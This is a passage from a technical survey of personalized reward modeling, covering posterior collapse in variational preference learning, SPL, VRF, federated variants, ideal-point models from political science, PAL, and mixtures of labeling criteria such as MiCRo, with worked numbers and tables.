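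Kim and Kim observed collapse with penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so a high weight cannot explain it. They measured collapse by the share of active units, which are the coordinates of $z$ whose posterior mean has a variance above 0.005 across the evaluation data. The table gives this share for VPL and for their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), on versions of UltraFeedback-P with two and four types of simulated user.

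| Language model | KL weight | VPL, two types | SPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 73% | 0% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 93% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% | 70% | 0% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 92% | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 90% | 0% | 86% |

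VPL collapsed at every penalty weight with four types. With two types, it collapsed at the lowest weight but not the middle one, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty caused the collapse.

The share of active units is an imperfect measure of whether the latent vector helps predict users' choices. With two types and the middle weight, VPL kept about 90% of its units active, but its accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of a single reward's. Its latent vector varied between users without improving predictions, perhaps because it recorded what the labeled pairs were about instead of which responses the user liked. An encoder could also store useful information in differences too small to pass the threshold for an active unit.

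The evidence on sparse data is mixed for the same reason. When Kim and Kim used two to four labeled pairs per user instead of up to eight, VPL's share of active units on the four-type data rose from zero to 31%, but its accuracy stayed at the level of a single reward model.

A more direct check is to replace $z$ with random noise from the prior and measure how much the predictions change. With SPL, predictions stayed clearly better with the latent vector than with noise, while with VPL the difference was negligible throughout training.

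### Mirroring flipped preferences

SPL came from an experiment in which Kim and Kim created an imaginary counterpart for each real annotator by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, then ran the encoder again. On the Pets data, a collapsed encoder returned the same mean and variance for an annotator and their counterpart. A working encoder returned means with opposite signs, $\mu_{\text{swap}}\approx-\mu$, and almost the same variances.

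Bayes' rule predicts this in a simple case. Suppose the prior is symmetric around zero and flipping the sign of $z$ flips the sign of every reward gap. Then the original choices are as probable at $z$ as the flipped choices are at $-z$, so the two posteriors are mirror images.

SPL builds this pattern into training with a guidance loss. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of the variance, the loss for one annotator is

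$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first term is therefore zero when the means are opposite, and the second is zero when the log-variances point the same way. The full objective is the negative evidence lower bound plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$, with $\lambda=0.00001$ and $\eta=0.1$ in the main experiments.

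Exact mirroring is too strict when people share some preferences. Suppose accuracy adds 2 to the reward gap for everyone, and brevity adds $z$. An annotator at $z=1$ prefers a short, accurate answer to a long, false one by 3, and an annotator at $z=-1$ still prefers it by 1. Flipping either annotator's choices gives someone who prefers the false answer, and no position on the brevity scale describes such a person. Poddar and colleagues' Pets data avoid this problem because the encoder's pairs only compare dogs with cats. The two types disagree on those pairs, so flipping one type's choices gives the other's.

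SPL makes two further changes. The first is a flow, a series of invertible steps that reshapes the encoder's normal distribution so that it can be skewed or have several peaks. Besides the mean and variance, the encoder outputs a context vector $c$ for the real annotator and $c_{\text{swap}}$ for the flipped one. Half their difference, $c_d=\tfrac12(c-c_{\text{swap}})$, changes sign when the labels flip, and half their sum, $c_s=\tfrac12(c+c_{\text{swap}})$, does not. Each step of the flow uses the first to shift the latent vector and the second to stretch it:

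$$z_k=\mu_k(z_{k-1},c_d)+\sigma_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1}.$$

This separation encourages the reshaping to preserve the mirror pattern but does not guarantee it. Kim and Kim prove a smaller upper bound on the mirroring error for this flow than for one that mixes the two kinds of context, but the error itself may not be smaller. Two steps gave the highest accuracy on the four-type data, 62.2%, compared with 60.6% for one step and 61.9% for four.

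The second change is in the decoder. SPL uses $z$ to compute a scale and a shift for each coordinate of the response's embedding, rather than placing $z$ beside the embedding, where the network can easily ignore it.

Ablations suggest that the flow contributes most. With the 8B model and four types, adding only the guidance loss to VPL still led to collapse. One reason may be that the cosine depends almost entirely on direction, so two opposite vectors can satisfy the loss while both shrink toward zero. Adding only the flow raised active units to 11%, and adding both the flow and the guidance loss raised them to 94%. But the flow with the new decoder reached 93% without the guidance loss, and adding the loss improved accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.2%. The loss mattered more with the 3B model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. Without the loss, SPL still uses the flipped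 labels to compute $c_d$ and $c_s$.

Preventing collapse helped most on the four-type data, where VPL had failed completely. SPL was about 4.5 to 5 percentage points more accurate than a single reward there, but only about 1 point more accurate on the two-type data.

### Shared bases and federated priors

Two later designs keep the encoder but change where it gets information about other people. Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) compares each user with a set of shared preference patterns. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedVPA-GP, which adapts VPL to data that stay on users' own devices.

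| Model | How it forms the posterior | Prior | How the latent vector affects the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Self-attention over pairs | One normal distribution | Input to the decoder beside the response |
| SPL | Normal distribution reshaped by a flow | Standard normal | Scales and shifts the response's embedding |
| VRF | Product of one normal distribution per pair | Mixture of shared bases | Sets weights on shared reward functions |
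| FedVPA-GP | Normal distribution computed on the device | Mixture of other users' posteriors | Adds to the scores for options A and B |

VRF's encoder processes each labeled pair separately and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for it. Multiplying the resulting normal densities gives the user's distribution:

$$\sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i \sigma_i^{-2}},\qquad \mu_u=\sigma_u^2\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

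Pairs with smaller variance get more weight. If one pair has mean 1 and variance 0.25 and another has mean 3 and variance 1, the combined mean is 1.4 and the combined variance is 0.2.

Lee and colleagues interpret $\sigma_u$ as uncertainty from both scarce data and varied preferences. The formula captures scarce data, because each added pair lowers the variance. It does not capture conflict between pairs, because the variance does not depend on their means. Two pairs with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.5, whether their means are 3 and −3 or both 3. A user with varied tastes can have a high $\sigma_u$ only if the encoder assigns high variance to the individual pairs.

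VRF then measures the distance between the user's distribution and each of $K$ bases, which are also normal distributions, learned during training. The squared distance is the average over coordinates of $(\mu_u-\mu_k)^2+(\sigma_u-\sigma_k)^2$, and a softmax turns the distances into weights $w_{uk}$ that favor nearby bases. Each base has its own reward function $\phi_k$, and the user's reward is $\sum_k w_{uk}\phi_k(x,y)$. The bases resemble types, but a user is usually a blend of several.

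If the bases disagree about a pair, VRF also makes the prediction less confident. Let $m$ and $v$ be the weighted mean and variance of the bases' reward gaps. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

For a user with equal weights on two bases whose reward gaps are 3 and −1, $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 4. The prediction is 0.65, whereas the mean gap alone would give 0.73. A mixture model that gave the two types equal probability would predict 0.61.

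VRF uses the mixture of all the bases as its prior, so the KL penalty draws users toward common patterns of preference instead of toward a single center. A separate loss keeps the bases at least a set distance apart, which addresses the same problem as merging types in EM. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, removing the separation loss lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7%, and so did using a standard normal prior. Replacing the product of normal distributions with a plain average had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across the three datasets.

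FedVPA-GP is designed for federated learning, where sparse data are unavoidable. Each device (a client) trains on its own user's comparisons and normally sends only model updates to a server. FedVPA-GP clients also send the mean and variance of their latent vectors, which total 256 bytes per round. The comparisons never leave the device, but the latent vector itself describes the user's preferences.

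Each client's prior is a mixture of the posteriors that other clients sent in the previous round. The client learns a preference score $\pi_j$ for each peer $j$ and computes the mixture weights as

$$w_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((\log\pi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where the $g_j$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the peer with the largest $\log\pi_j+g_j$ would select each peer with probability proportional to $\pi_j$. The softmax replaces this all-or-nothing pick with smooth weights, so that gradient descent can adjust the scores, and a lower temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to a single pick. The discrete choice is therefore about whose posterior to borrow, while the latent vector itself stays continuous.

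The server also sorts clients into discrete types by grouping their means with K-means and assigning each client to one of $M$ prototype vectors. A loss then pulls the client's latent vector toward its prototype and keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other. This resembles hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF, and developers again have to choose the number of types. Koo and colleagues set $M$ to two, the number of groups they had simulated. Their balanced K-means makes clusters of equal size. With eight clients of one type and two of the other, it would have to place at least three majority clients with the minority.

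Training can also weaken the decoder directly. One model's training hides the frozen language model's preference between the two responses from the decoder half the time, so that only the latent vector can then explain the choice.

In the FedVPA-GP experiments, half of the clients held only helpfulness comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset, and the other half held only harmlessness comparisons. With GPT-4o judging against a frozen baseline, the helpfulness win rate of a plain federated VPL fell from 56.2% for clients seen in training to 49.3% for new ones, while FedVPA-GP's fell only from 65.3% to 63.2%. The latent vectors of the two groups separated clearly, but this may partly reflect subject matter, since responses to harmful requests differ from ordinary ones whatever the user prefers.

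The printed model predicts a choice by adding an adjustment $f(z)$ to the scores for options A and B, and this adjustment does not depend on what the two responses contain. For a fixed $z$, it can make a client favor whichever response comes first, but it cannot make one client favor helpful responses and another harmless ones when the order is random. The printed training procedure also computes $z$ from the same labeled comparison that the model then predicts. Either the code differs from these formulas or the reported gains come from another part of the system.

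## Ideal-point models, in which people and answers share a space

An ideal-point model places people and answers in the same space. A person's vector marks the answer they would like best, and they tend to prefer whichever of two answers is nearer to that point. This gives the vector a definite meaning, whereas in Variational Preference Learning its meaning depends on how the decoder learns to use it.

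Suppose answers differ only in length, on a scale from 0 to 1, and annotators compare a short answer at 0.2 with a long one at 0.8. Annotators whose ideal points are below the midpoint, 0.5, prefer the short answer, and those above it prefer the long one.

### From unfolding to roll-call votes

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop the model in 1948–49, according to *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir by his former student Amos Tversky (1992). Tversky explains that everyone wants more money and less pain, but with attributes such as temperature or risk, most people prefer an intermediate level, and they differ about which. Coombs traced this to two principles, that good things satiate and bad things escalate. An answer's length may work the same way, since extra detail becomes less useful while the effort of reading keeps growing.

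Coombs's unfolding technique uses people's rankings to place both the people and the options on a line. This is possible because few rankings are consistent with any one placement of the options. Four answers have six midpoints, which cut the line into seven segments, so at most 7 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. If the line represents length, nobody can rank both the shortest and the longest answer above one in between. With enough rankings, an analyst can recover the order of the answers without knowing it in advance.

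The rankings also carry some information about distances. Call the answers A, B, C and D, from shortest to longest. Someone who prefers C to B but A to D must be above the midpoint of B and C and below the midpoint of A and D. That is possible only if the gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and B.

Later researchers added random error and applied the idea to other kinds of choice. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) uses paired comparisons to place consumers and products as points in a shared space. *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1983) treats each US Senate vote as a choice between two policy positions.

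Poole and Rosenthal point out that the errors are useful. If every senator always voted for the nearer position, the votes would reveal only the dividing line. Positions at 0.2 and 0.8 would produce the same votes as positions at 0.4 and 0.6. With error, senators near the line are less predictable when the two positions are close together, so the votes also help estimate how far apart the positions are.

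A senator who always takes the same side is also hard to place, because any point beyond the last dividing line fits equally well. Poole and Rosenthal suspected this problem in their first estimates because Ted Kennedy and Jesse Helms were so far from their nearest neighbors. An annotator who always picks the shorter answer would be hard to place for the same reason.

### Squared distance gives a linear choice rule

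Let $a$ be a person's ideal point and $x$ and $y$ the positions of two answers, in any number of dimensions. If utility is minus the squared distance, the utility of $x$ exceeds that of $y$ by

$$-\|a-x\|^2+\|a-y\|^2 = 2a\cdot(x-y)-\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2.$$

Expanding the squares produces $\|a\|^2$ twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and the difference is linear in $a$. For the answers at 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is $0.6-1.2a$, which is zero at the dividing line.

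With logistic noise, this is a Bradley-Terry model. If $\kappa$ is again how sharply choices respond to utility, the reward is

$$r_a(x)=\kappa\big(2a\cdot x-\|x\|^2\big).$$

The first term has personal coefficients and the second is the same for everyone. In economists' terms, the model is a random-coefficient logit with $\|x\|^2$ as an extra attribute that everybody weights equally. With $\kappa=10$, an annotator at 0.2 picks the short answer 97% of the time, one at 0.4 picks it 77% of the time, and one at 0.7 picks it 8% of the time.

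The linear rule depends on squaring the distance, and it implies that people farther from both answers pick the nearer one more reliably. Poole and Rosenthal used a bell-shaped utility instead, because they thought political actors would hardly distinguish between two positions that were both very far from their own.

The usual alternative is a linear reward, as in the simplest logit models and in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). With a linear reward, someone who likes length always prefers the longer answer. In the ideal-point model, extra length helps until the answer reaches the person's favorite length and hurts after that.

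The two models are hard to tell apart if everyone's ideal point is outside the range of the answers. For example, someone with an ideal point of 10 would always choose the longest answer on a length scale from 0 to 1. The models are identical if all answers are equally far from the origin, because the shared term then cancels.

The ideal-point model is also less flexible than a logit that includes squared length as a freely weighted attribute. In the earlier example of three answers, a one-dimensional ideal-point model can fit the people who liked the medium answer best but not those who liked it least, because its shared term penalizes extremes for everyone.

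An advantage of this restriction is that the point where a person switches from preferring one answer to the other does not depend on $\kappa$, whereas in a linear model a careless annotator can look the same as one with weak preferences. For example, an annotator at 0.2 with $\kappa=5$ and one at 0.35 with $\kappa=10$ both pick an answer at 0.2 over one at 0.8 with probability 0.86. But between answers at 0.2 and 0.4, the first annotator leans toward 0.2 and the second toward 0.4. A model can use such differences only if it gives each person a separate $\kappa$. *MixDPO* (2026) objects that methods based on ideal points generally assume everyone's preferences are equally strong.

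### Comparisons as test questions

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) note in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* that the squared-distance model is equivalent to the two-parameter item response model used in educational testing. In that model, each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. In a vote or comparison, the ideal point takes the place of the student's ability, and the difficulty sets the dividing line between annotators who tend to prefer $x$ and those who tend to prefer $y$. Discrimination is proportional to $x-y$, so comparing two very different answers reveals more about an annotator than comparing two similar ones.

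Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 votes by members of the 106th US House. The model used a single number for each member and classified 89.9% of the votes correctly.

Annotators' comparisons are much sparser than senators' votes. With $n$ people, $m$ votes and $d$ dimensions, the model has $nd+m(d+1)$ parameters, or 1,168 for 100 senators, 534 votes and one dimension. If 10,000 annotators each judged 20 pairs that nobody else saw, a one-dimensional model would have 410,000 parameters to estimate from only 200,000 choices. A reward model avoids this by computing each answer's position from its text, so every comparison helps to place all the answers.

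Some recent methods use only part of this structure. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a learned bias for each annotator to a reward margin that everyone shares. These resemble the personal and shared terms above, except that the shared part can take any shape in training and the bias concerns a chosen attribute of the responses. In a test with 60 simulated annotators and about 400 judgments from each, the estimated biases on one attribute correlated at 0.95 with the true ones. Using a single bias for everyone predicted judgments no better than chance for a class of annotators whose bias ran against the average.

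*PEBS* (2026) instead addresses differences in how annotators use a 0–100 rating scale. It cites item response theory as background but relies on shrinkage, which pulls each annotator's estimate toward the average when that annotator's data are noisy.

### How PAL places people and answers

*PAL* applies the ideal-point model to language models. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents it as a link between alignment and older work in political science and psychometrics. PAL has three parts: a map $f$ from a language model's embeddings to the shared space, $K$ prototypes that all users share, and a list of nonnegative weights for each user that sum to one.

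The map $f$ is needed because distance between embeddings may not match people's sense of similarity. Two answers with opposite advice can have similar embeddings if they discuss the same subject. In the smaller versions of PAL, $f$ is a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model, while the larger versions train the language model along with $f$.

PAL comes in two forms. In PAL-A, the prototypes are points $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and user $i$ has the ideal point

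$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

The network maps the prompt and response together to $f(x;x_c)$, where $x_c$ is the prompt's embedding, and maps the user's point $a_i$ to $f(a_i)$. The response with the smaller squared distance between $f(x;x_c)$ and $f(a_i)$ is more likely to be preferred. Each user's point stays the same for every prompt.

In PAL-B, the prototypes are functions $g_1,\dots,g_K$ of the prompt. The user's position is $z_i(x_c)=\sum_k w_{ik}\,g_k(x_c)$, so a person's tastes can vary with the prompt, as they can in *MiCRo*. PAL-B scores a response by the inner product of $f(x)$ and $z_i(x_c)$. Because $f$ places all responses on a sphere around the origin, the shared term in the squared-distance formula cancels, and ranking responses by inner product gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

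Each training step draws a random batch of comparisons, computes each user's position from the current weights, and adjusts the map, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the prediction error. Training does not use expectation-maximization. PAL's definition allows the link between distance and choice to vary between users, but the printed algorithms use one loss function for all users.

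*PAL* recommends PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can require more engineering to train well. The paper's main language experiment does little to test whether people have intermediate favorites. It labels pairs of Reddit summaries by length, with one group always preferring the longer summary and the other the shorter, so a "more is better" reward with a separate weight for each group would also fit the labels.

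### Why a new user needs only K weights

For a new user, PAL keeps the map and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. Suppose two prototypes are at 0.1 and 0.9 on the length scale. If a user picks an answer at 0.2 over one at 0.8, and one at 0.5 over one at 0.1, and makes no errors, the ideal point must be between 0.3 and 0.5, so the weight on the second prototype is between 0.25 and 0.5. Since the weights sum to one, PAL learns only $K-1$ free numbers for each new user when there are $K$ prototypes, even if each prototype has thousands of coordinates.

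The mathematics is simplest for PAL-A with a linear map $f(x)=Ax$. Write $M=A^\top A$, let the columns of $P$ be the prototypes, and let $w$ be the user's weights. The log-odds of preferring $x$ to $y$, with a logistic link, are

$$2(x-y)^\top MP\,w \;-\; x^\top Mx+y^\top My.$$

For a new user, only $w$ is unknown. Each comparison gives $K$ features, $2(x-y)^\top MP$, and a fixed offset, so finding $w$ is a logistic regression. The same holds for PAL-B even when its networks are nonlinear, because the weights are applied to the networks' outputs. In PAL-A with a nonlinear map, the weights pass through $f$, so the search may stop at a local optimum.

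*PAL* proves two bounds for the linear case, assuming that the compared items are random points on a sphere. Let $D$ be the embedding dimension, $N$ the number of training users and $m$ the number of comparisons from each. For known users, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the cost of learning the map and the prototypes, which all users share. The third reduces to $K/m$, the cost of learning one person's weights. Once $N$ is at least of order $D^2$, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with $K$. An earlier result by Canal and colleagues, without prototypes, had it growing with $D$.

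For new users, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

Only more training users can reduce the first term. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, $D^2$ is about a million. The loss in the theorem is never above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about a million users, far more than a typical preference dataset has. PAL can do much better in practice. On the summaries labeled by length, about 20 comparisons were enough to predict new users' choices roughly as well as those of known users.

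### What the choices leave open

Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole space preserves all distances, so the predictions stay the same. Stretching it changes the distances, but a smaller $\kappa$ cancels the effect. Clinton and colleagues' model allows even more transformations because it estimates separate parameters for each vote. Any invertible matrix can transform the ideal points without changing the predictions if the inverse transforms the votes' directions.

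Political scientists remove this freedom by fixing some of the points. A $d\times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries and a shift has $d$, so $d(d+1)$ restrictions are needed. In one dimension, Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Kennedy at −1 and Helms at +1. In two dimensions, they fix both coordinates of three legislators. Another option in one dimension is to give the ideal points a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but left and right can still be swapped.

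PAL trains without such anchors, so two runs on the same data can return different axes. The printed formula for PAL-B makes a response less likely to win when its inner product with the user's position is larger, but this is harmless because training can reverse the sign of every $f(x)$.

An axis can have a real meaning if the original coordinates do. Coombs and his wife Lolagene, a demographer, studied preferences about family size in many countries. Tversky reports that ideal points for the number of children and for the balance between boys and girls described these preferences better than ideal numbers of boys and of girls. The first pair of axes is the second turned by 45 degrees. If only ordinary squared distance mattered, both pairs would fit equally well, since

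$$(b-b_0)^2+(g-g_0)^2=\tfrac12(s-s_0)^2+\tfrac12(t-t_0)^2,$$

where $b$ and $g$ are the numbers of boys and girls, $s=b+g$, $t=b-g$, and the subscript marks the ideal. One pair can fit better only if people treat a departure from the ideal total differently from a departure from the ideal balance.

The coordinates of a text embedding have no such meaning. Developers could create anchors by writing reference answers intended to differ only in length and fixing their positions, but the axis would also reflect any other differences between the answers. An earlier version of *PAL* describes its framework as interpretable. That is fair for distances, since a developer can read the answers closest to a user's point without any anchor, but not for the axes.

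### Partial membership and single types

Equal weights in PAL place an annotator halfway between two prototypes, which statisticians call mixed membership. In a mixture model, responsibilities of one half each mean instead that the annotator belongs to one of two types and the analyst doesn't know which.

The two interpretations can lead to very different predictions. Suppose the types or prototypes are at 0 and 1, $\kappa=10$, and an annotator chooses between a short answer at 0 and a medium one at 0.5. An annotator halfway between the prototypes picks the medium answer 92% of the time. A mixture model with equal responsibilities predicts only 54%, because the type at 0 nearly always picks the short answer and the type at 1 nearly always picks the medium one. More choices from the same annotator would settle which model is right. The mixture's responsibilities would move toward one type,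 while an annotator in the middle would keep choosing medium answers over both extremes.

Mixed membership includes single types as a special case where each user puts all the weight on one prototype. *PAL* simulated the two kinds of population, and the ideal points it recovered followed similar trends in both.

PAL represents each annotator by mixing prototype points, while other methods, such as Variational Reward Factorization, mix rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) mixes rewards using a method called LoRe, in which each annotator's weights on the $K$ shared rewards also sum to one. With squared distance and a linear map, mixing points and mixing rewards predict the same choices, because the difference in reward between two answers is linear in the weights. PAL-B also mixes rewards in effect. The two approaches differ in PAL-A with a nonlinear map, because the map can send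 the halfway point between two prototypes far from the halfway point between their images.

Because the weights sum to one, PAL also cannot place a user outside the region that the prototypes enclose. With prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7, it would place a user whose true point is 0.1 at 0.3, and would wrongly predict that this user prefers an answer at 0.4 to one at 0.1. *PAL* acknowledges this limit and suggests learning new prototypes as users arrive.

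Widening the region makes the prototypes and their weights ambiguous. If all users are between 0.3 and 0.7, prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7 predict every choice as well as prototypes at 0.1 and 0.9 do. A user at 0.4 has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the first pair, but 0.625 and 0.375 on the second. The weights are therefore not population shares, and a prototype may describe nobody. A developer who chose a policy to protect the worst-off prototype could protect a preference that no annotator holds.

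## When the hidden mixture is of labeling criteria, not of people

An annotator may choose one answer for its accuracy and the next for its tone. Annotators may also have received different instructions for different batches of comparisons. The hidden variable then belongs to the comparison or the batch, so sorting annotators into types will not reveal it.

### A type for each comparison

Let type $k$ now stand for a criterion, such as accuracy or brevity, with its own reward $r_k$. If criterion $k$ decides a share $w_k(x)$ of the comparisons on prompt $x$, the probability of annotator $i$'s record is

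$$P(D_i)=\prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

In a mixture of annotator types, the sum is outside the product. Here it is inside, so every comparison gets a new draw.

Switching between criteria can look like noise. Suppose everyone judges gift advice by brevity 60% of the time and by detail 40% of the time, with the 90% and 10% rates from the necklace example. The short answer still wins 58% of comparisons, but two choices by the same person now differ 49% of the time, compared with 18% under stable types. Identical annotators who choose at random would also differ from one choice to the next 49% of the time.

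If each record holds a single comparison, the product has one factor and the two formulas are the same. Developers can therefore fit a mixture over comparisons without annotator identifiers, but they cannot tell from the fit whether the components represent people or criteria. If they know which batch each comparison came from, they can treat each batch as an annotator with a single type.

A single reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can apply a criterion that the prompt reveals, scoring code on accuracy and poems on tone. If every weight $w_k(x)$ is 0 or 1, the mixture is equivalent to one such reward. A mixture adds something beyond a single reward model when the criterion varies between comparisons with similar prompts.

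### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to create hidden context from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged one part of it on which response was more helpful and honest, and the other part on which was less harmful. The prompts in the first part were mostly ordinary requests, while many in the second were attempts to elicit harmful behavior, so reward models trained on both parts could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion, so the new labels are noisy.

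The researchers then trained distributional models, which output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one score. One version outputs the mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$ of a normal distribution, and a categorical version outputs probabilities for ten reward levels. The effect of hidden context shows up in

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]},$$

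the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. A lower value means more hidden context.

| Criterion for the labels | $r^2$, normal | $r^2$, categorical | Jailbreak rate, single reward | Helpfulness accuracy, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Both versions have their lowest $r^2$ on the pooled labels, but the value is hard to interpret alone, because 0.53 is both the normal version's value for pooled labels and the categorical version's value for harmlessness alone. A developer needs a single-criterion dataset for comparison, which someone who does not know the criteria will not have. The developer also cannot infer the cause from a low $r^2$, because conflicting values and random errors widen the distribution too.

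The jailbreak rate is the share of 187 response pairs in which the harmful response scores higher than the safe one. The prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The harmful response usually does what the user asked, so it looks good on one criterion and bad on the other, and its reward distribution is wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore ranked responses by the first percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. With the categorical model, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. With the normal-distribution model, the jailbreak rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4%.

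Real disagreements are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested the normal version on the two datasets in which they had studied disagreement. In 54.9% of random comparisons on one dataset and 57.3% on the other, it ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The normal version also predicted individual choices about 11 to 13 percentage points less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Their own version, which uses ties and the strength of each preference, raised the detection rates to 61.5% and 58.2% and matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy.

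### How MiCRo separates and selects criteria

A distributional model shows that judgments of a response vary, but it does not learn a reward for each criterion. *MiCRo* does this in two stages:

1. Put $K$ linear reward heads on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Train them, along with a small router network that outputs the weights $w_k(x)$, to maximize the mixture probability of each comparison. The penalty for unequal weights applies here.
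2. Freeze the heads and retrain the router on comparisons that come with a written context $c$, such as a request for easy-to-follow instructions. The main experiments use 50 of these per attribute.

In the second stage, the router learns to predict a target weight for each head,

$$\omega_k\propto f_k(x,c)\,p_k^{1/\tau},$$

where $f_k$ is the router's current weight and $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to the observed choice. At $\tau=1$ this is Bayes' rule. The experiments use 0.001 or less, which makes it almost a hard assignment. If two equally weighted heads give the choice probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the target favors the first by about 290,000 to 1.

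The training data for the main tests had a mixture of criteria built in. HelpSteer2 has separate ratings for five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and RPR covers nine, including factual accuracy and humor. The researchers turned each attribute's ratings into binary comparisons, removed the attribute's name and pooled the results. They also dropped training pairs on which every attribute favored the same response, so a larger share of the remaining pairs had conflicting attributes than in the original data. Preference-700K, by contrast, combines existing binary datasets.

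| Training data | Test data | Single reward | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.811 |

The 16-point gain on RPR mostly reflects how badly the single reward does when trained on deliberately conflicting labels. It picks the right response only 33% of the time on scientific rigor and 42% on factual accuracy. With ordinary binary data from preference-700K, the gain is about one point. MiCRo's router also trained on written context, while the single reward had only binary labels, so some of the gain may come from the context alone.

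The paper also reports an average accuracy of 0.921 on RPR using the best head for each attribute. This figure is optimistic because the test labels determine which of the ten heads is best. The heads did specialize, but mainly into two types. One head is right on every clarity comparison and 96% of those on factual accuracy, but only 35% of those on humor. Another reaches 95% on humor and 90% on creativity, but only 28% on clarity. Seven of the other eight heads resemble one of these two.

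*MiCRo* offers a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the comparisons come from several subpopulations. The benchmark in the proof is a predictor that knows the source of each comparison, and a mixture without that knowledge has the same error. With two equally common criteria and rates of 90% and 10%, a single reward and a mixture both predict 50%, for a loss of 0.69 per comparison. Knowing the criterion would reduce the loss to 0.33. (The printed bound also averages each subpopulation's choice probability over independently drawn pairs. By symmetry that average is always one half, so the term for diversity is zero. Computing the variance separately for each pair fixes this.)

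The theorem therefore supports using context, and one of the paper's results fits this reading. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, a mixture with fixed weights scored 0.606 on RPR, slightly below the single reward's 0.622, while MiCRo with context scored 0.844. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the fixed mixture's reported score is 0.784, but its scores on all nine attributes are identical whether it was trained on RPR or HelpSteer2, which suggests a copying error.

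### Sorting disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues give a fuller list of the criteria at work in ordinary data. They sorted 100 disagreements by hand from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and developed ten categories from them. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 more disagreements from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

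| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
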